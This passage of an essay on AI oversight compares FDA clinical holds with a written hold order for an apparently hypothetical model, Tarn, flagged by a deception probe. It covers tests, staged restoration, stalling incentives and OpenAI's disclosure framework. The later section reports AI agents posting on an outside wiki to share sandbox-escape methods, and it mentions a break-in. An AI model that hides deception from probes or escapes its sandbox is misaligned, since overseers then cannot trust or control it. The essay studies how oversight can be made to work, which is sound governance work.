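Clinical holds apply to experimental treatments. When the FDA wanted to stop the sale of an approved treatment in July 2025, it first asked the manufacturer to stop selling it.

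Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles. Its maker, Sarepta, stopped shipping it to patients who could no longer walk, after two of them died. On 17 July, the patient organisation PPMD's *Sarepta Therapeutics Announces Update on ELEVIDYS Label, Company Restructuring* (2025) reported that a committee of specialists was proposing an extra immunosuppressive drug to protect these patients' livers. A third death became public that day. A 51-year-old man had died in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for a different form of muscular dystrophy, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *Sarepta halts Elevidys shipments following FDA pressure*.

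On 18 July the FDA put Sarepta's trials for that other disease on clinical hold and asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. All three patients appeared to have died of acute liver failure, and both treatments use the same type of virus to deliver a gene. Sarepta refused. In a letter the next day, Sarepta (2025) argued that the man had received a different dose of a product made by a different process, and that there was no new safety information about Elevidys patients who could still walk.

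Sarepta gave in on 21 July and paused all US shipments from the end of the following day, saying it needed to keep a productive working relationship with the FDA. On 25 July the FDA announced an investigation into the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys. Three days later it concluded that the treatment had not caused his death and told Sarepta it could resume shipments for patients who could walk. Fierce Pharma's *FDA takes U-turn on Sarepta's Elevidys* objected that the announcement addressed none of the three deaths that had led to the pause.

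After six days without shipments, the restrictions on Elevidys were the same as on 17 July. This makes Sarepta's original position look reasonable, but it does not show that the FDA was wrong to ask for the pause. Patients receive Elevidys once and nobody can remove it, whereas a patient who waits six days can still have it. Given the shared virus and a new death, a short pause was probably justified, even for a disease that gets worse with time.

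How the FDA stopped shipments is harder to defend. For the trials on hold, Sarepta had a right to written reasons within 30 days and to an answer within 30 days of its complete response. The request to stop shipping Elevidys was informal, as CGTLive points out, and gave Sarepta neither right. Because nobody had published conditions for ending the pause, outsiders could not tell whether it ended because of new evidence or because the FDA had changed its mind.

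If Northmere's safety team only asked the head of training to pause Tarn, it would rely on the same kind of pressure but without a regulator's influence. A written order is better for both sides because the people who want Tarn back also learn what they have to show.

### An order for Tarn

By the time Northmere's panel meets, the safety lead has stopped Tarn's coding work, much as an FDA director might impose a hold by telephone. The panel's written order replaces that stop. It could read as follows, with days counted from the probe result.

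| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The deception probe fired on 40 of 1,000 long coding tasks. False alarms should account for about 10. |
| Dispute | The interpretability team suspects intent to deceive. The second team thinks the probe detects the topic, because 28 of the 40 tasks concern monitoring, audits or fraud. |
| Basis | The panel puts the probability of misalignment at about 30%. The threshold is 9% for long coding tasks and 20% for the riskier training environments. |
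| Stopped | Long autonomous tasks, training or evaluating other models, using Tarn's output as training data, the riskier training environments, and public release of Tarn. |
| Allowed | The other training environments, short code changes that an engineer reviews, and answers to questions, except about this case or company security. |
| Tarn Chat | Stays on sale while the safety team runs the probe on it. The panel decides on it separately by day 10. |
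| Investigation | Both teams may run Tarn in a sandbox with no internet connection. Nothing it writes there may enter products or company systems. |
| Response | The head of training answers the four questions below by day 42. |
| Decision | The panel says within two days whether the response is complete, and decides within seven days of receiving a complete one. |
| No decision | The restrictions stay in force until the panel decides in writing. |
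| Appeal | The board committee hears appeals while the order stays in force. |

The order should also deal with jobs that Tarn has half finished. The US National Institutes of Health's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* advises sponsors to find out quickly whether patients already in a trial may keep taking the drug. If Tarn is halfway through moving a database, stopping it immediately could do more damage than letting it reach a point where an engineer can take over. The safety lead should approve each exception by name and set an end time.

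The response has to answer four questions:

1. Does the probe fire as often when Tarn merely translates or summarises documents about audits, where it has nothing to hide?
2. Does a second probe, built from different data, also fire on Tarn?
3. When researchers strengthen or weaken the internal pattern behind the hits, does Tarn become more or less deceptive?
4. In which week of the training run did the extra hits begin?

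The head of training writes the response because that person wants the restrictions lifted and so has reason to finish it. The two teams are responsible for the experiments, and either can attach an objection. An answer counts even if it is unwelcome or the experiment was properly done but inconclusive. Otherwise, a question that nobody can settle would keep the panel's clock from starting.

Northmere should give the panel seven days to decide, rather than the FDA's 30. The panel already knows the case, so seven days should be enough. The restrictions on training and internal use cost up to $10 million a week, so waiting 30 days would cost up to $43 million.

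The panel should also be stricter than the FDA about new problems. If the experiments reveal a different fault, the panel should issue a new order with its own evidence and questions. If it could add a fifth question to the existing order on day 45, the head of training would never know what was enough to lift the hold.

### Refutation, repair and safeguards

A hold makes sense while the expected harm it avoids, p·h, is greater than its expected cost, (1 − p)·c. The panel can lift the hold if the finding is refuted, which lowers p; if engineers repair the fault, which gives Northmere a different model with a lower p; or if safeguards lower h enough to make the remaining risk tolerable.

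Refuting the finding would not prove that Tarn is aligned. Suppose the probe fires just as often when Tarn translates audit reports, and strengthening the pattern does not make Tarn more deceptive. Then the second team was probably right about the topic, and the 40 hits are almost no evidence of Tarn's intent. The probability that Tarn is misaligned returns to Northmere's starting 5%, which is low enough to lift every restriction.

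A repair is harder to verify, since Tarn might stop setting off the probe without becoming honest. It would be more convincing to go back to a checkpoint from before the extra hits began and remove the tasks that seem to have caused them. Someone should also check the repaired model with a method not used in the repair.

Safeguards could end the hold on coding work even if the dispute remained unsettled. At p = 30%, holding the coding agents is worthwhile if a misaligned Tarn would do more than about $11.9 million of harm a week through them. The current estimate is $50 million. The agents could return if engineers checked every change before it took effect and prevented 76% of that harm. If the checking cost $1 million a week, a hold would sacrifice only $4 million of net benefit, so the engineers would have to prevent 81%.

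Northmere can estimate this figure by planting flaws in Tarn's code and counting how many the engineers find. If they catch 90 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 82% and 95%, which is just enough. The estimate may be too high, because flaws that a model hid deliberately might be harder to find than the planted ones.

### Why one clean behavioural test is not enough

The head of training may propose lifting the hold sooner if Tarn passes one more behavioural test. A pass would be evidence, but its strength depends on how often a misaligned model would fail the test.

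Suppose a sound model always passes the test and a misaligned one fails 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of misalignment by 0.8, from 8:19 to 6.4:19, so p falls from 30% to 25%. To bring p below the 9% threshold for internal use, the test would need to catch at least 76% of misaligned models, and nobody at Northmere knows of a test that does.

Seven different tests that each caught 20% would also be enough if their errors were independent. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since a model that recognises one test as a test is likely to recognise the next. Northmere also can't count the 500 clean runs it already has, because it took them into account when it set the starting probability at 5%.

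A behavioural test also leaves the original observation unexplained, since a model that deceives on certain tasks could still behave perfectly in a test. To refute the finding, someone has to show what else made the probe fire. If the topic explains the hits and Tarn also passes a demanding behavioural test, the panel can lift the hold with much more confidence than after either result alone.

Conversely, a probe that detects nothing would not cancel out a clear case of Tarn lying to an engineer, because the probe might have missed the lie.

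### Restoring access in stages

One example of a reason for a hold in FDA's *IND Application Procedures* is a plan to dose everyone in a trial at the same time when the drug could cause an unpredictable acute reaction. If doctors stagger the doses and the first patient reacts, they can stop before dosing the rest. Northmere can stagger the return of Tarn's coding work in a similar way.

| Stage | What Tarn may do | Condition for the next stage |
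|---|---|---|
| 1 | Answer questions and make short reviewed changes, as during the hold | The panel lifts the hold in writing |
| 2 | Carry out up to 400 long tasks a week, away from sensitive systems, with engineers checking every result before use | One week without an attempt to evade a control, and a satisfactory rate of planted flaws caught |
| 3 | Carry out all 2,000 long tasks a week, with monitoring and spot checks | Four weeks without a serious incident |
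| 4 | Work on sensitive systems and help to train or evaluate other models | None, but entry requires a separate panel decision and a working way to detect deception |

The last condition matters most if the panel lifted the hold because the probe was detecting the wrong thing, since Northmere would then have cleared Tarn but no longer have a working detector.

Each stage costs money, so it should give Northmere a real chance of finding something. Suppose p is 5% when the panel lifts the hold. A week at 400 tasks instead of 2,000 has an expected cost of $3.8 million in lost work and avoids only $2 million in expected harm. On those figures alone, Northmere should skip stage 2.

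But suppose that checking all 400 results has a 50% chance of exposing a misaligned Tarn, and that engineers could not check 2,000. Stage 2 then has a 2.5% chance of revealing the problem, which saves an average of $1.25 million for every week the problem would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The stage is worth its cost if a misaligned Tarn would have gone unnoticed for at least two more weeks, which seems likely for a model that hides what it does. If nobody carefully checked the 400 results, the stage would only delay useful work.

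### How far the FDA is a good model

The FDA's procedure depends on the FDA being an outside authority. A sponsor needs an application in effect before it can give a new drug to anyone, so it has a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions. The FDA's reviewers also lose no revenue when a trial stops. Northmere needed nobody's permission to train Tarn or let its engineers use it. Its panel has only the powers that the company's managers have given it, and the managers could withdraw those powers during a dispute. The order would be more secure if Northmere wrote the procedure into its SB 53 compliance document.

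The FDA also sees an application before the first patient receives a dose. A hold at that point delays a possible treatment but doesn't interrupt one that anyone relies on. Northmere's panel, however, has to stop a model that already carries out 2,000 long tasks a week. The FDA's approach would be more useful for Tarn's successor, if Northmere had to submit its evaluations and receive an answer before engineers could use the model.

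Drug reviewers also usually know what is missing. A sponsor without a certificate of analysis can have the batch tested and submit the certificate. But the experiments on Tarn are research and may fail, so the panel should agree on the four questions with outside specialists, who may know that one of them can't yet be answered reliably.

Northmere should be more open than the FDA. The FDA does not normally disclose that an application exists, so the public mostly learns about a hold from the company. A hold can cut a small company's value by 15%, which gives companies reason to say as little as possible. If Northmere kept its order equally private, nobody outside could check whether it had lifted the restrictions for the reasons it had set in advance. It could publish a short version of the order without technical secrets, or at least give an outside evaluator the full order and the final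 decision on the day the panel signs each.

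## Review deadlines and the incentive to stall

Northmere's order gives the head of training until day 42 to respond and the panel seven days to decide, but it sets no penalty for missing either deadline. Someone who benefits from a longer dispute could be late on purpose. Who benefits depends on whether Tarn is restricted during the dispute and on what happens when the time runs out.

### What stalling is worth

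To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out Northmere's own experiments and assumes that the case depends on a review by an outside evaluator. The evaluator needs 20 days of full access to Tarn, its checkpoints and the transcripts. Each day of restrictions costs Northmere 1 unit, which is at most about $1.4 million under the panel's order. There is a 30% chance that the evaluator confirms the finding. If it does, Tarn stays restricted for another 60 days while engineers repair it.

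If Northmere cooperates from the first day, its expected cost is

20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38

Now suppose the restrictions lapse on day 30 and the review closes the same day, whether or not it is finished. Northmere can withhold access throughout, pay 30 units, and get Tarn back without the review reaching a result. Stalling saves it 8 units, or about $11 million.

Northmere could stall the review without openly refusing to cooperate. If it takes 11 days to approve the evaluator's accounts, only 19 days remain, too few to finish the review. To an outsider, this would look like an ordinary delay over security checks.

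A later lapse date would help in this example. Let R be the number of days the review needs, q the probability of an adverse result and D the extra days that such a result brings. A developer gains by stalling until the lapse date T whenever

T < R + qD

With Northmere's numbers the right-hand side is 38, so the developer would do better to cooperate if the lapse date were day 40. But a developer that privately estimates q at 90% would stall against any lapse date before day 74. A fixed lapse date is therefore least effective for developers with the most reason to expect bad news.

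Stalling is no longer advantageous if the time limit starts only when the evaluator has full access. Northmere then loses 15 units from a 15-day delay before the review begins, and its total expected loss rises to 53 units.

### What happens when the time runs out

The table compares five rules. The last two columns give Northmere's expected cost in units.

| Rule | Who gains from delay | If Northmere cooperates | If it withholds access |
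|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction during the dispute | Northmere | 18 | 0 for as long as the dispute lasts |
| Restriction lapses on day 30 and the review closes | Northmere | 38 | 30 |
| Restriction lasts until someone clears Tarn | Anyone who wants Tarn kept off | 38, plus 1 for each day the evaluator runs late | 53 after a 15-day delay |
| Evaluator has 20 days, starting from full access | Nobody, if both sides agree on what full access means | 38 | 53 after a 15-day delay |
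| Restriction tightens on day 30 if the review is unfinished | Anyone who wants a stricter hold | 38 | 60.5 after a 15-day delay |

With no restriction, Northmere loses nothing while the review is open and 18 units on average once it ends. Its managers can always prolong the dispute without dishonesty by asking for one more experiment. If the dispute outlasts Tarn's useful life, Northmere avoids the loss entirely.

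A hold that lasts until someone clears Tarn gives the evaluator too little reason to finish. Suppose an evaluator that stops on day 20 has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong answer does 200 units of harm. Every 10 extra days halve the chance of error, but the delay does 10 units of harm. The first 10 extra days reduce the expected harm from error by 10 units, which only offsets the harm from delay. The next 10 reduce it by 5, so the evaluator should stop by day 30. But if the evaluator bears none of the harm from delay and expects blame for any mistake, it has a reason to continue long after that. Northmere's interpretability team might not object, because Tarn would stay restricted without the team ever having to prove its case.

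A restriction can also tighten when the time runs out, as with a reactor's shutdown clock. On day 30 the partial hold on Tarn might become a full hold on training and internal use, at 2.5 units a day. This rule is the harshest on a developer that stalls, but it is just as harsh on the developer if the evaluator is late.

The Rose Sheet's *EWG Seeks Realistic FDA Review Deadlines In Sunscreen Innovation Act* describes a dispute over such a default in a bill to speed up the FDA's review of sunscreen ingredients. The Environmental Working Group, an advocacy organisation, supported the bill but opposed a default that would let certain ingredients onto the market if the FDA missed its deadline. Under the FDA's rules for drug trials, a new trial may begin if the agency does not respond, but a trial on hold stays on hold.

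The right default depends on which side caused the delay. The restriction should continue if Northmere withholds access, but there is a good argument for relaxing it if Northmere has handed over everything and the evaluator is late.

### What the calculation leaves out

Northmere may want to know whether Tarn is deceptive, because it bears some of the harm from misaligned coding agents. In the earlier figures, its share was $10 million a week, or 1 unit a day. If Northmere stalls until day 30 and then puts Tarn back to work unexamined, it can expect to lose 0.3 units a day, which would cancel the 8 units it saved after about 27 days. A developer that plans to use a model for months and counts its own risk honestly should therefore cooperate even under the lapsing rule. Its managers may still stall, accepting a possible loss later to avoid the certain cost of the hold this month.

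Developers sometimes stop even when nobody can force them to. OpenAI paused training in August 2026, and Mowshowitz quotes Altman telling the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models had shown "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down. But OpenAI had already had a public break-in, and a company may be less inclined to investigate a contested probe score.

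Competition makes stalling more attractive. Suppose a rival releases a better model on day 30, and Northmere then loses 3 units instead of 1 for each day its model is held. Its expected loss from cooperating rises from 38 to 68, while its loss from stalling until the lapse date stays at 30.

Concern for its reputation could lead Northmere to stall or to cooperate. A confirmed finding might drive away customers, which gives Northmere another reason to avoid a result. But customers might also distrust a company that locks out its evaluator, and Northmere would cooperate if that distrust cost it more than 8 units. Customers can only react to a lockout they know about, so publishing the dates on which the evaluator asked for access and received it would help.

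The calculation also assumes that Northmere will always want Tarn back. If a successor will be ready in 35 days, Northmere can refuse access, wait for the successor and lose 35 instead of 38, even under the rule that counts the review period from the day full access is granted. The hold would still have kept Tarn off sensitive systems, but nobody would know whether the successor had the same fault. A hold should therefore cover later models trained from the same base or on Tarn's output until someone has examined them.

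### How deadlines change decisions

Deadlines can also make reviewers decide badly, and the best evidence comes from drug approvals. Until 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return the FDA had to review nine in ten drugs on time, which meant within six months for priority drugs and 12 months (later 10) for the rest. If the FDA missed the target, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

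In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published a study of the FDA's drug review deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs that received more time. FDA officials, including Clark Nardinelli, disputed the study the same year.

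Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with data from a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They used the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008 to estimate how likely the FDA was to approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. For priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the approval rate was eight times as high in month 6 as in month 4. By month 8 it had fallen nearly twelvefold. For standard drugs, the rate peaked in month 12, and when the deadline moved to 10 months, the peak moved to month 10, which is hard to explain on medical grounds.

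The evidence that these decisions were worse is weaker. In a sample of 337 drugs, Carpenter and his colleagues compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and how many drugs already treated the same condition. The odds of a later black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high.

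Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. The researchers suspect that the FDA rushed the last stage of its reviews. In a 2003 survey, its staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and government inspectors worried that deadlines encouraged a rush to finalise labels. Outside expert committees also reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines took effect.

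Nardinelli rejected the new results as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that the 2012 paper left out obvious confounding variables (other factors that could explain the link between deadlines and safety problems) and that its data contained clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added such variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Even if they are right about safety, approvals may still have bunched before the deadlines.

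A later paper, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021), found a similar pattern around dates that no law had set. Drug approvals around the world surge at the end of each month, before major national holidays and in December. Across the US, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea, December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice its share of the days in a year. The drugs approved before these informal deadlines were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, particularly the drugs that regulators had rushed most. This makes it more plausible that haste does harm, although these drugs too may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure.

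Nobody in this debate has shown that regulators should work without deadlines. Faster reviews bring useful drugs to patients sooner, and the net benefit may be positive, according to the 2012 paper. Carpenter said he was not arguing for abandoning the deadlines, but he thought other mechanisms might balance speed and rigour better, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Deadlines May Compromise Drug Safety by Rushing Approval* (2008).

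Northmere's panel might rush into either lifting or keeping the restrictions on Tarn. The 2012 study covered only approved drugs, and it notes that a rejection before the deadline often only sends work back to the company, with much less risk to the FDA's reputation than an approval. A panel short of time might keep Tarn restricted for the same reason.

FDA approvals fell sharply after the review deadline. Once a drug was late, it no longer counted towards the agency's target, so the agency had less reason to hurry. Northmere's panel may likewise overrun by much more than a day if it misses its seven-day limit, so the order needs a second deadline.

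Cohen and colleagues suggest a "holding tank", in which regulators review some drugs from busy periods a second time before giving final approval. Tarn's return in stages could serve the same purpose. If the panel lifts the hold on the last day allowed, someone who took no part in the decision could check the reasoning while Tarn is still restricted to 400 long tasks a week.

### OpenAI's deadlines for disclosure

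On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a framework for telling the public about misalignment in its models. Its earlier disclosures had been irregular. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI admitting that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. OpenAI published six new cases with the framework, the earliest from October 2025, 11 months before.

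Any employee can now flag a possible case. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks:

| Track | Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may require notice to outsiders or a broader safety review | None |

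These deadlines are for publishing a report. The framework does not require OpenAI to restrict the model in the meantime, so a company could meet every deadline and keep the model in full use.

They would still be useful in a dispute like Northmere's. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI may disclose a case before it finishes investigating or starts to correct the behaviour. A company will find it harder to prolong a dispute that outsiders know about. It is less clear whether a contested probe result would count as a case, since the six published reports all describe things that models did.

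OpenAI's own staff decide which track a case goes on, and that determines its deadline. The slow track, for the most complicated cases, has no deadline, though these may well be the most serious cases. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI would have put the Hugging Face break-in on the slow track. OpenAI has a fair reason for this, because complex cases take longer to understand and an early report could expose another company's weaknesses. But nothing forces OpenAI to move a case off the slow track.

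An earlier episode, the wiki incident, shows how much can depend on a label. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reconstructs it from an investigation led by the Nightingale Collective. On 24 May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. They left roughly 17,000 posts under more than 3,700 names. The agents were working on timed web-search tasks and used the site to share answers and methods for escaping their sandboxes with each other.

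A moderator noticed the posts in June and began deleting them. On 21 June someone browsed the wiki from OpenAI's network in San Francisco, and the posts stopped the next day. OpenAI did not mention the episode publicly until after the investigators published their report on 4 September, 75 days after that visit.

OpenAI said it had treated the wiki episode as a research matter. It had historically reported misalignment in research publications, which have no deadline. It says it handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that the company thought the wiki activity resembled behaviour it had already reported. That defence is reasonable for one more example of a known fault, but much weaker for thousands of posts on someone else's website, which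 the moderator had to clean up without knowing where they came from.

After the report appeared, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard for Revealing AI Alignment*. But its new framework might not have led to faster disclosure. If OpenAI had put the case on the 12-day track on 22 June, it would have aimed to publish by about 9 July. Because the episode affected an outside party, though, OpenAI could easily have put it on the slow track.

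OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes a way to track, investigate and disclose cases. The company plans to work out more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. A deadline for the slow track would be a simple improvement. For example, OpenAI could use a short notice within 30 days to disclose that a case exists, what kind of model it concerns and whether it affected outsiders, even if the full report took months.

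Northmere has the same weakness. If the second team is allowed to label the probe result a measurement error, the company might never open a case, so no deadline would apply. The safety lead should therefore open a case for any result that meets the minimum standard of evidence, and the panel should decide how to classify it.

### Ways to make stalling unprofitable

The most direct remedy is to stop the review clock whenever the developer refuses access. In the example, this turns a saving of 8 units into a loss of 1 unit for every day of delay. But both sides could exploit the phrase "full access". An evaluator could keep asking for more files to gain time, and Northmere could hand over millions of unsorted records on the first day and claim to have complied. The order should list the files, accounts and staff that the evaluator needs, and someone outside both teams should confirm in writing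 when the evaluator has them. Later requests should stop the clock only if that person agrees that the review can't continue without them.

Northmere could also make the panel renew the hold every few weeks and give written reasons each time. Having to name the unfinished experiment and say when it will end makes it harder for the panel to extend the hold out of habit, though a busy panel may copy the same paragraph each time. The hold could also lapse because Northmere has withheld the evidence the panel needs to renew it, so the rules should accept a refusal of access as a sufficient reason for renewal.

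Automatic escalation moves an undecided case to a more senior body on a fixed date. This protects Northmere from a slow panel and gives the panel a reason to finish, since it will otherwise lose control of the case. But the senior body will know less about probes and will need time to learn. Escalation can even encourage stalling. If the head of training expects the board committee to be more sympathetic than the panel, he will want the panel to run out of time.

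Under a narrowing hold, restrictions end over time unless the evaluator justifies keeping each one. This limits the harm from restricting a sound model and forces people to ask which restrictions still matter. But on its own, it rewards delay. Suppose Northmere loses 1 unit a day for the first 20 days of the hold, half a unit a day for the next 20, and nothing after that. It can withhold access throughout and lose 20 + 10 = 30 units, the same as when the hold lapsed on day 30. Only days on which the evaluator had full access should count toward narrowing the hold.

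Another remedy is adverse inference, assuming that withheld evidence would have hurt the side that withheld it. If developers refuse access in 40% of cases where the model is misaligned and 10% where it is sound, a refusal multiplies the odds of misalignment by 4, from 8:19 to 32:19. This raises p from 30% to 63%, which is high enough to stop all of Tarn's training.

Northmere's managers don't know whether Tarn is deceptive. If they would refuse equally often whether or not it is, perhaps to protect customers' data or trade secrets, a refusal is no evidence and p should stay at 30%. Adverse inference is easier to defend on a narrow point that the managers can check. For example, if Northmere will not hand over the checkpoint from week 3, the panel could assume that the extra hits began after it. Northmere would then have to go back to an earlier checkpoint or produce the missing file.

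Even with these rules, a dispute can continue indefinitely if each side can always ask for another test, so someone has to be able to end it on the evidence available. Northmere could name in advance an outside arbiter who would have seven days to lift the hold, continue it for a stated period or convert it into lasting limits on Tarn. Only new evidence could reopen the case.

A single arbiter may be wrong, and one with a week to decide will also face the time pressure that Carpenter and others have studied. A fixed term and a fee that doesn't depend on the result would make the arbiter more independent of Northmere but no better at reading activations, so Northmere should choose someone who already has that skill.

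Northmere could combine several of these remedies in the following timetable:

1. The evaluator has 20 days from the date on which it receives full access. The clock stops if Northmere withdraws access.
2. The panel then has seven days to decide. It may extend the review once, by up to 14 days, if it names the experiment that is missing.
3. If the panel does not decide in time, the case goes to the arbiter, who has seven days.
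4. If the arbiter is late too, Tarn moves to the stage of 400 fully checked long tasks a week.

If Northmere cooperates, it waits at most 48 days for either a decision or Tarn's partial return. Each day it withholds access extends that limit by a day, and the hold never lapses while the evaluator is waiting for files.

The last step will worry some people, because an arbiter's delay does not make a deceptive model safer. It should therefore apply only if the engineers catch enough planted flaws to meet the 81% standard for lifting a hold with safeguards. Otherwise, Tarn should stay off and Northmere should appoint another arbiter.
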